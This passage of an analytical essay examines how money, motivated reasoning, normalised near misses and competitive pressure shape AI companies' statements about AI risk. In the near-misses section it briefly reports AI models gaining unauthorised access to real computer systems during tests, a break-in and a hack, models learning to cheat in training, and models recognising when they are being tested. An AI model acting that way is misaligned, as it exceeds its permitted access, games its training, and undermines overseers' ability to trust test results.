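This section has so far used the experts' view as the standard, but the public may mean something different by "risk". *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes how experts and lay people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Two of the lay groups ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements closely followed the number of deaths in a typical year. Lay people could estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but their idea of risk also included whether people had chosen the danger and could control it, whether it might kill many at once, and whether the people exposed to it also benefited.

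AI scores badly on most of these. Nobody outside a few companies chose to develop it, and in the Future of Life Institute's survey, people ranked the companies fourth among those who should decide how advanced AI develops, after international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. Some people also object to AI for reasons that a forecast of harm can't measure. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59.4% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", even though more people expected it to make the average person's life better (45.4%) than worse (34.9%).

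Fairness could explain part of the gap in optimism too. Suppose AI makes the country 10% richer over 20 years, but all the gain goes to a fifth of the population and everyone else ends up slightly poorer. An economist who said AI had helped the national economy would be right, and so would the four in five people who said it had made their lives worse. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that worries about economic fairness were central to the public's pessimism in a May 2026 poll.

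A good objection to spending the most on the dangers people find most frightening or unfair is that this will sometimes save fewer lives than spending based on the number of deaths. People can reasonably treat a risk imposed on them as worse than an equally large risk they chose, but their lack of consent doesn't make the risk any larger. Someone who says AI is almost certain to destroy humanity is making a factual claim, and disliking AI companies isn't evidence for it.

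Distrust can, however, be a legitimate reason for a higher estimate when a company is the main source of evidence about its own product. Suppose that a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the company says it is safe. If a careful company always says this about safe systems and mistakenly says it about one dangerous system in ten, the chance of danger falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 2.4\%$$

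If the company would say the same about any system, its statement is not evidence and the chance remains 20%. Two people with the same facts can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight if only one of them trusts the company. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust can also make people ignore warnings. In the Public First poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity are trying to make their products look powerful, though about half thought the leaders mean it.

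People's trust in AI also depends on politics. At the end of 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University. By August 2026, after a change of president, this had shifted to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Each side may reasonably trust AI more when its own party oversees it, but they can't both be right about which party makes it safer. Their views on regulation changed much less, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still in favour of strict regulation.

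## How does commercial interest affect what AI companies believe and say?

Three in four Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and the money at stake is an obvious reason. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing fiercely while both prepare to sell shares to the public. A company in that position can gain or lose a lot depending on what people believe about AI risk.

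Money could distort what people at an AI company believe and say about risk in several ways. Someone who joins may come to believe that the work is safe. Worried people may avoid such jobs or leave them, leaving a less worried staff even though nobody has changed their mind. Or employees may say things in public that they don't believe. To tell these effects apart, a researcher could collect anonymous risk estimates from people before they joined a company, a year later and when they left, and compare them with what the same people said in public.

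| If money mainly affects | Private estimate after joining | Leavers compared with stayers | Private views compared with public ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Changes | Similar | Similar |
| Hiring and staying | Doesn't change | Different | Similar |
| Public statements | Doesn't change | Similar | Different |

Nobody seems to have published a study of how commercial interest affects what an AI company believes and says. The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments, other industries, and what employees of AI companies have chosen to reveal.

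### Experiments on honest judgement

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested whether having a stake in a dispute changes what people sincerely believe about it. Pairs of students read the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. The researchers randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for a close guess.

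Both students had read the same file and both earned more by guessing accurately, yet the plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the defendants'. Their views of a fair settlement differed by almost $18,000. In a later experiment, the two sides' guesses differed by about $18,500 when students knew their role before reading the file, and by about $7,000 when they learned it afterward. Most of the bias therefore came from how people read the evidence. An AI researcher who reads a company's safety tests after joining it is in a similar position to the students who knew their role first.

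Don Moore, Max Bazerman and Loewenstein found a similar effect in professionals whose job is to be impartial. They asked 139 auditors at a large American accounting firm to judge some ambiguous entries in a company's books. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts. In another experiment, people playing the seller's auditor valued a firm about 30% higher than people playing the buyer's auditor, even when the researchers paid them to match the view of impartial experts.

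These participants had only played a role for a short time. AI employees have real salaries and shares, and they spend years among colleagues with the same interests, so the effect on them could well be larger. In the lawsuit experiment, the judge awarded roughly $31,000, and the students' guesses differed by about half that amount. A bias of that size might turn an honest estimate of 10% into 7% or 14%, but not into 0.1%. Estimates of extinction risk may be more open to bias than guesses about a lawsuit, since far less evidence constrains them.

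Surveys of AI staff show little sign of a large effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel found few differences between professions, and Field's industry respondents were only slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. But neither survey compared people's views before and after they took a job, and general questions about risk may miss the belief that money distorts most. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Someone who believes that AI is extremely dangerous can still find it convenient to think that everyone else would build it less carefully, because this lets her keep her job with a clear conscience. That belief may also be true, which makes motivated reasoning hard for outsiders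 to detect.

### Industry money in medicine, tobacco and AI research

In medicine, researchers have measured the effect of industry money many times. Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled the evidence in a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. Studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. If 60 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall.

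The sponsored studies did at least as well on the usual checks of quality, so careless methods don't explain the difference. Some of it probably comes from choosing a weak drug for comparison, and some from choosing what to publish. Erick Turner and colleagues reported in 2008 that American regulators held records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 of them positive. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared in a journal, and 11 appeared in a way that suggested the drug had worked. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the regulators' figure was 51%. Published trials can mislead readers this badly even if most of the people running them are honest.

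The gap was far larger in tobacco. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. Motivated reasoning could explain this gap, but so could the industry choosing reviewers who already agreed with it. The companies' own files also show insincerity. In 1963 the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

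AI research depends heavily on industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had a company co-author, and that by 2021 companies were building 96% of the largest models. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied AI professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies.

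These figures measure how common conflicts of interest are, but not how they affect researchers' conclusions. To measure that effect, someone would have to repeat Barnes and Bero's study with papers on the dangers of AI, asking people who don't know who funded each paper to rate its conclusion, then comparing the ratings by funder. Until then, the drug industry is probably a better guide to the effect than the tobacco industry. AI companies, like drug companies, run many of the important tests on their own products and decide which results to release. Unlike tobacco companies, they also publish alarming findings about their products, and their staff warn the public about those products.

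### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

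Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low but feared what would come once AI began to improve itself. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Fortune, 2026).

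Neither company immediately answered Huamani's requests for comment. A few days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he accepted that commercial incentives could make the risks worse and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'* But he also said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry as a whole. That reading is generous, because Coxon's post said that neither company was acting responsibly. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI backed Amodei's call and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is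 right".

Coxon's claim about private fear rests on conversations that outsiders can't check. Marks's remark supports it, as does reporting by Axios, whose reporters spoke to dozens of people inside the two companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and the colleagues who publicly agreed with him work on safety. The leaders' public statements haven't been especially reassuring either. Altman said "We face existential risk" in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, so if executives are more frightened in private, the difference is one of degree.

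### Who joins and who leaves

Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well. Hiring and resignations explain this difference better than money does, because both companies stand to earn enormous sums from AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that disagreement over AI's dangers was one reason people left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Their departure would have made OpenAI's staff calmer on average and Anthropic's more worried from the start, without changing anyone's mind.

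Recruitment can then sustain the difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of a responsible practice it was known for. People who dismiss AI risk have less reason to choose a company on those grounds. Anthropic's hiring therefore probably favours people who worry about AI risk, though selection after hiring may have a different effect.

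Resignations push the other way. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 30 put the risk at 30% and 70 put it at 2%. The average estimate is 10.4%. If half of the worried employees resign, the average among those who remain is

$$\frac{15 \times 30\% + 70 \times 2\%}{85} \approx 6.9\%$$

A company can become less worried about AI risk when worried employees leave, even if no individual becomes less worried. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. But a few well-known resignations don't show that worried employees leave more often than calm ones, who rarely explain their departures publicly. Companies could check this in their exit interviews.

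### Do companies play the danger down or play it up?

Critics accuse AI companies of playing down the danger of AI in public to avoid regulation, and also of exaggerating it to advertise their products. If companies play down the danger, we would expect their leaders to sound more worried in private than in public, and to resist strict rules. If they exaggerate it, we would expect their leaders to sound more worried in public, and to avoid warnings likely to cost the companies money.

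The advertising theory became popular after Coxon's posts. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone is also worth a massive share of society's resources, and that the warnings haven't hurt business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also argues that warnings of extinction can double as advertisements for the technology's power. OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 when it held back a model called GPT-2 on the grounds that it was too dangerous. According to The Straits Times, the only effect of its eventual release was to make people more curious about what OpenAI was building.

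Some warnings work as advertisements because the ability that frightens people is also the one for sale. When Amodei said in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, employers could see a way to cut their wage bill. When Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too good at finding flaws in software for general release, companies with software to protect had a reason to want it. The theory that warnings are marketing fits these examples much better than it fits warnings of extinction, because the risk that a later version might kill people gives nobody a reason to buy a chatbot.

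Extinction warnings might attract investors, but they also invite political alarm and regulation, which advertisers normally avoid. According to Fortune, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's posts. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that pauses would hurt the companies just when they need fast growth to justify their share sales, and concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure".

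Coxon had little to gain from raising Anthropic's value, because he resigned two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but a post accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to have been meant to promote them. Big Technology mentions that whistleblowers can win book deals, podcast appearances and jobs at campaign groups. That incentive could affect what an individual says, but it doesn't make the warning a company's advertisement.

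In a more sophisticated version of the theory, which the Los Angeles Times reports some cynics believe, the leading companies want regulation that would make it harder for new competitors to emerge. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests another motive, which is that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best way to sell the business. If every company slowed down together, each could save money without falling behind. Both motives are plausible, and Amodei's proposals would partly serve them. But a policy can benefit a company and still be right, and he would have reason to propose a joint slowdown whether or not he was sincere.

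The limited evidence that insiders are more frightened in private than in public counts against the advertising theory and in favour of the idea that companies play the danger down. According to the Los Angeles Times, Coxon also accused both companies of downplaying the power of what they were building. A wish to avoid regulation would not explain this well, because Amodei's essay asks governments to impose rules on the industry. Coxon's explanation was that executives want to sound sensible. People who say that everyone may soon die risk seeming mad, whether or not they have a financial interest in the industry.

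The companies' statements serve their interests in a subtler way than either theory suggests. They admit a large danger from future systems and from the race between companies, while describing their present products as low-risk and themselves as careful. Amodei's reply to Coxon followed this pattern. A customer can accept all of it and keep buying. It may also be accurate, and Coxon, who had no reason to flatter his former employers, agrees about present models. He told CNN that these models might hack into infrastructure and cause a lot of damage but were not intelligent enough to cause extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Each company's claim to be more careful than its rivals deserves the most distrust, because every company has the same reason to make it and they can't all be right.

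Even if AI companies are sincere, their judgement may not be reliable, because sincere people can still be biased in their own favour, as the students in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiment were. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

### How near misses become normal

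An organisation can also come to accept a danger gradually, without anyone deciding to. The best-known study of this is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first seen hot gas damage a seal in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the problem, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable. When worse damage followed, they did the same, accepting slightly more risk each time.

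Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to a schedule, as she had expected. Years of commercial and political pressure had shaped what everyone regarded as normal, so nobody had to choose between money and safety. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them, partly because the data seemed inconclusive. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the official investigation later included the flights without damage, it showed that seals had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four of the colder ones.

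Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have since reproduced part of this in experiments. They asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in a third. People judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one. In later work, they found that people became more willing to take risks when a near miss was described as a disaster that had not happened, but more careful when it was described as one that had almost happened.

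Some reassurance from a harmless near miss is reasonable. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that one AI escape in ten causes serious harm, or that one in a thousand does. After five harmless escapes, the chance that the worse figure is right falls to

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.9^5 + 0.999^5} \approx 37\%$$

Her estimate of the danger per escape falls only from about 5% to about 4%, so if escapes then become twice as common, the total danger rises. The calculation also works only if all escapes are alike, which is unlikely when each new model is more capable than the last.

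About a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Meta also acknowledged that its AI had carried out a hack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, which is usually when people come to treat near misses as normal.

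So far, the companies have mostly done the opposite. They disclosed the incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI also temporarily stopped training a powerful model, the Los Angeles Times reports. Amodei described the OpenAI incident as a near-disaster. He called it "easy to dismiss", but argued that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage. He wanted every leading company to act as if the incident had been its own. By November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators embedded among its staff.

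Other signs are less reassuring. Amodei told CNN that when developers look back at such behaviour, they find they had mistakenly included training exercises that encouraged models to cheat. That may well be right, but NASA's engineers also found a cause for each damaged seal, and each explanation made the next launch easier to approve. Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he said was once science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. A company that first treated this as an emergency and now treats it as routine would be a clear case of what Vaughan described.

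Outsiders could better judge what AI companies say about risk if the companies published how many tests they run as well as how many go wrong. The Los Angeles Times reports a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents in 2026, but without the number of tests, nobody can tell whether the models have become less reliable or are doing more. Companies could also state in advance which kind of incident would make them stop, so that outsiders could see if they later changed the standard.

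The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the *Challenger* accident, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 and its managers at about 1 in 100,000. (NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.) The managers launched because they thought the risk was tiny. At Anthropic, by Marks's account, senior staff are more worried than other staff. Getting used to near misses can't fully explain why the company's leaders continue to develop AI, because they think the risk is serious.

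### Money already spent

People who have put a lot into a project often put in more when it goes badly, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between two divisions of a company. Some had chosen which division to fund in an earlier round, and others were told that a predecessor had chosen. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million.

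Musk's company xAI raised $20 billion in a single round, according to Outlook India. Investment on this scale isn't a simple case of escalation, the bias towards spending more on something that is failing. Revenue has grown faster than almost everyone forecast, and Karpf notes that Anthropic has made a profit in two consecutive quarters. To show that past spending was distorting the companies' judgement, one would need to find them continuing projects that a newcomer with the same information would abandon.

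Escalation is a more serious worry for the reasoning behind a company like Anthropic. Its founders bet that a careful company at the front of the field would make the whole industry safer by showing that a company can follow good practices and still succeed. A critic could reply that another strong competitor has only made everyone go faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but writes that he thinks the record supports the strategy. He made that decision himself and has defended it for six years, and Staw's students did worst when they were judging their own decisions.

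Amodei has changed his mind on a related question, though. In 2023 he thought that slowing AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks it is necessary. Anthropic's leaders also say they have repeatedly given up revenue or part of their lead for the company's mission. These examples suggest that their commitment isn't blind, though none required them to conclude that founding the company was a mistake. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The promise would mean more if the company said now what evidence would convince it.

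### What insiders know

The best defence of the companies is that they know things other people don't, because their staff work with models months before the public sees them. For this reason, Axios thinks it would be reckless to ignore their warnings. Company leaders also have one of the better records in forecasting AI capabilities, although they have an obvious interest in predicting fast progress.

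Judging whether an AI could kill everyone takes more than knowing what the model can do. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, argues in Scripps News that an AI's attempt to create a deadly virus would probably fail, because one misplaced piece can ruin the whole virus. He adds that laws and controls on supplies already keep people from building chemical weapons whose blueprints are on the internet. An AI company's staff have no special knowledge of those obstacles. Insiders also disagree about the risk of extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complains that claims about it can't be proved or disproved.

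Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, suggests to Scripps News that insiders may also overestimate the danger for reasons unrelated to money. He thinks making a computer do something new is so profound an experience that it tempts people to expect limitless progress. He offers no measurements to support this, and recent AI forecasts seem to have underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it.

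Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies could help show whether employees' views on risk come from inside knowledge or from bias. They would see the same unreleased models and internal records as employees but own no shares in the company. They would privately record their risk estimates before they arrived and again after six months. If their estimates moved close to the employees' views, inside information would probably explain much of the difference between the companies and everyone else. If they saw everything and still disagreed, the employees' interests would be a more likely explanation. The company could not be allowed to pick the evaluators, and none of them could have chosen the work because they were already worried about AI risk.

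## What delays safety measures even when the risk is judged correctly?

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both say that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet both companies keep building more capable models. People who judge AI risk correctly could serve as a control group for testing whether bias alone delays safety measures. If the measures stall even among these people, bias isn't the only cause, and correcting everyone's estimates wouldn't end the delay.

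Nobody can confirm an estimate of extinction risk, so we can't be sure who judges it correctly. Good candidates are the 1,224 employees of leading AI companies who signed an open letter in July 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints their warning that AI progress might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways of slowing everyone together, rather than asking their employers to slow down, because each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

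### Two companies that know the risk

Competition can create pressure to delay safety measures even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both race to build better AI, or both slow down, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys the market is 2% if both slow down, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. Both companies know these numbers, which are correct.

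A company's expected gain is its market share multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens. For example, if two companies both slow down, each has 50% of the market and the chance of no catastrophe is 98%, so each can expect a gain of 50 × 0.98 = 49.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 49 | 18.8 |
| Company races | 75.2 | 45 |

The company does better by racing whether its rival slows (75.2 against 49) or races (45 against 18.8). This is a prisoner's dilemma: both companies race, and each ends up with 45 when it could have had 49 if both had slowed. They also raise the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 10%.

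So far, a catastrophe costs each company only its market. Suppose that a company also counts a further loss, $L$, for the people who would die. Slowing is then the better choice against a rival that slows if

$$49 - 0.02L > 75.2 - 0.06L$$

and against a rival that races if

$$18.8 - 0.06L > 45 - 0.10L$$

Both conditions simplify to $0.04L > 26.2$, so restraint is the better choice once $L$ exceeds 655, about six and a half times the value of the whole market.

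Anyone who cares about humanity would easily reach that threshold. If the 100 in the example is the $30 trillion market that Anthropic has described to investors, 655 is about $197 trillion. At $1 million a life, a company would reach the threshold by counting the deaths of 197 million people, or 2.4% of the world's population. But shareholders lose only their shares and their own lives, and the company doesn't have to pay for anyone else's death, so a company that considers only its shareholders' money can know the risk exactly and still race.

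Misjudgement can still affect the choice through the size of $L$. Scope insensitivity or motivated reasoning could lead an executive to count a catastrophe as less bad than she would on reflection. An executive who doesn't care about strangers reaches the same result without making a factual error.

The threshold also depends on how much one company can reduce the risk by slowing alone. In the example, slowing always cuts the risk by four percentage points. Suppose instead that slowing while a rival races cuts it by only one point, from 10% to 9%. Slowing would then make sense only if the company valued the further loss at more than 2,680. If slowing alone *raised* the risk, perhaps because the more careful company had dropped out of the lead, no value of $L$ would be high enough, and a company that cared more about catastrophe would have more reason to race.

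Beliefs about rivals can matter as well. In the original example they don't, because the threshold is 655 either way. In the 9% version, a company that sets $L$ at 1,000 gains 46.2 by slowing if its rival also slows, but loses 16.8 by slowing if its rival races. It should slow only if the chance that its rival will slow is above

$$\frac{16.8}{16.8 + 46.2} \approx 27\%$$

If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival would also slow down, and the true chance is 40%, it will race by mistake. Two companies that would both prefer to slow down could keep racing for years because each underestimates the other's willingness to do so.

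### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to slow down regardless of what its rivals did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company commits only to the first. Anthropic blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. One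 executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic argues that the risk could rise if it alone slowed down. If so, its decision follows from taking catastrophe seriously. But the same argument, if wrong, would let every company race while believing it was acting responsibly. Nobody has measured how one company slowing down affects the risk, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

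Anthropic would still delay AI development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, in which case Anthropic will match them. These conditions make sense if the main obstacle is uncertainty about rivals, but they don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

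Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons for the change. It had hoped that governments would have begun to act by the time models became dangerous, but the political climate had turned against regulation. It might also later need safeguards that no single company can provide. It cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A company that promised such protection would eventually have to stop development or break its promise.

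Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had already broken its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before keeping it had cost very much. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Rivals deciding whether to slow down can't rely much on a promise that Anthropic can rewrite before having to keep it.

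The criticism became louder when Anthropic sold shares to the public. On 18 November, the day before trading began, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the center's *AISN #86*. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to stop.

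The statement also says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is unfair, since the company announced the change and explained it at length. The charge about racing is harder to rebut. The Center for AI Safety argues that, by concentrating on programming, Anthropic has pushed more aggressively than any other company towards AI that improves itself. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This evidence suggests that Anthropic, which describes itself as caught in a race, is also one of the companies setting its pace.

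Anthropic's defence is its founding bet that rivals will copy a careful company, which Amodei calls a race to the top. This has partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first one, and OpenAI later matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. But the evaluators have not received everything they were promised. Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies did not give them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

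Companies have also adopted similar loopholes, perhaps by copying each other. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise the following year. The order of events fits a race to the bottom, but Anthropic might have made the same decision without OpenAI's clause.

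### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable.

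The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated how long such measures would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

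| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

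The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods on existing AI models and apply what they learn when pretraining begins. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies repeatedly, and the estimates assume it continues throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Even so, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

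Amodei's figure and the modelled one measure different things. Six weeks may be a large part of a company's lead over its rivals but hardly change when AI becomes dangerous. A modelled delay also doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be, and making it safer was Anthropic's stated purpose. But in September Amodei had argued for slowing down because an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if used well. On Gould and Bostock's figures, even the 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

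Outsiders can't easily check the delay, because only Anthropic knew when pretraining was supposed to start. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blogger concludes that the company did move something. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, so there is no sign that investors thought the delay would be expensive. But the rise is weak evidence of their view, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

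Anthropic's behaviour therefore fits the example fairly well. It gave up an open-ended promise that could have made it lose the race, then took a limited step that probably won't. The fit isn't perfect, because a company that cared only about market share would have had no reason to delay at all. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably lost a good part of its several-month lead by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. OpenAI has slowed at times too. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But it had released an earlier Astra model even though outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, Rodriguez reports.

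Anthropic's critics disagree about whether it has misjudged its rivals. Amodei puts American companies no more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Zvi thinks the lead is larger, which would make it easier to slow down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He wants American companies to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

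### Governments in the same position

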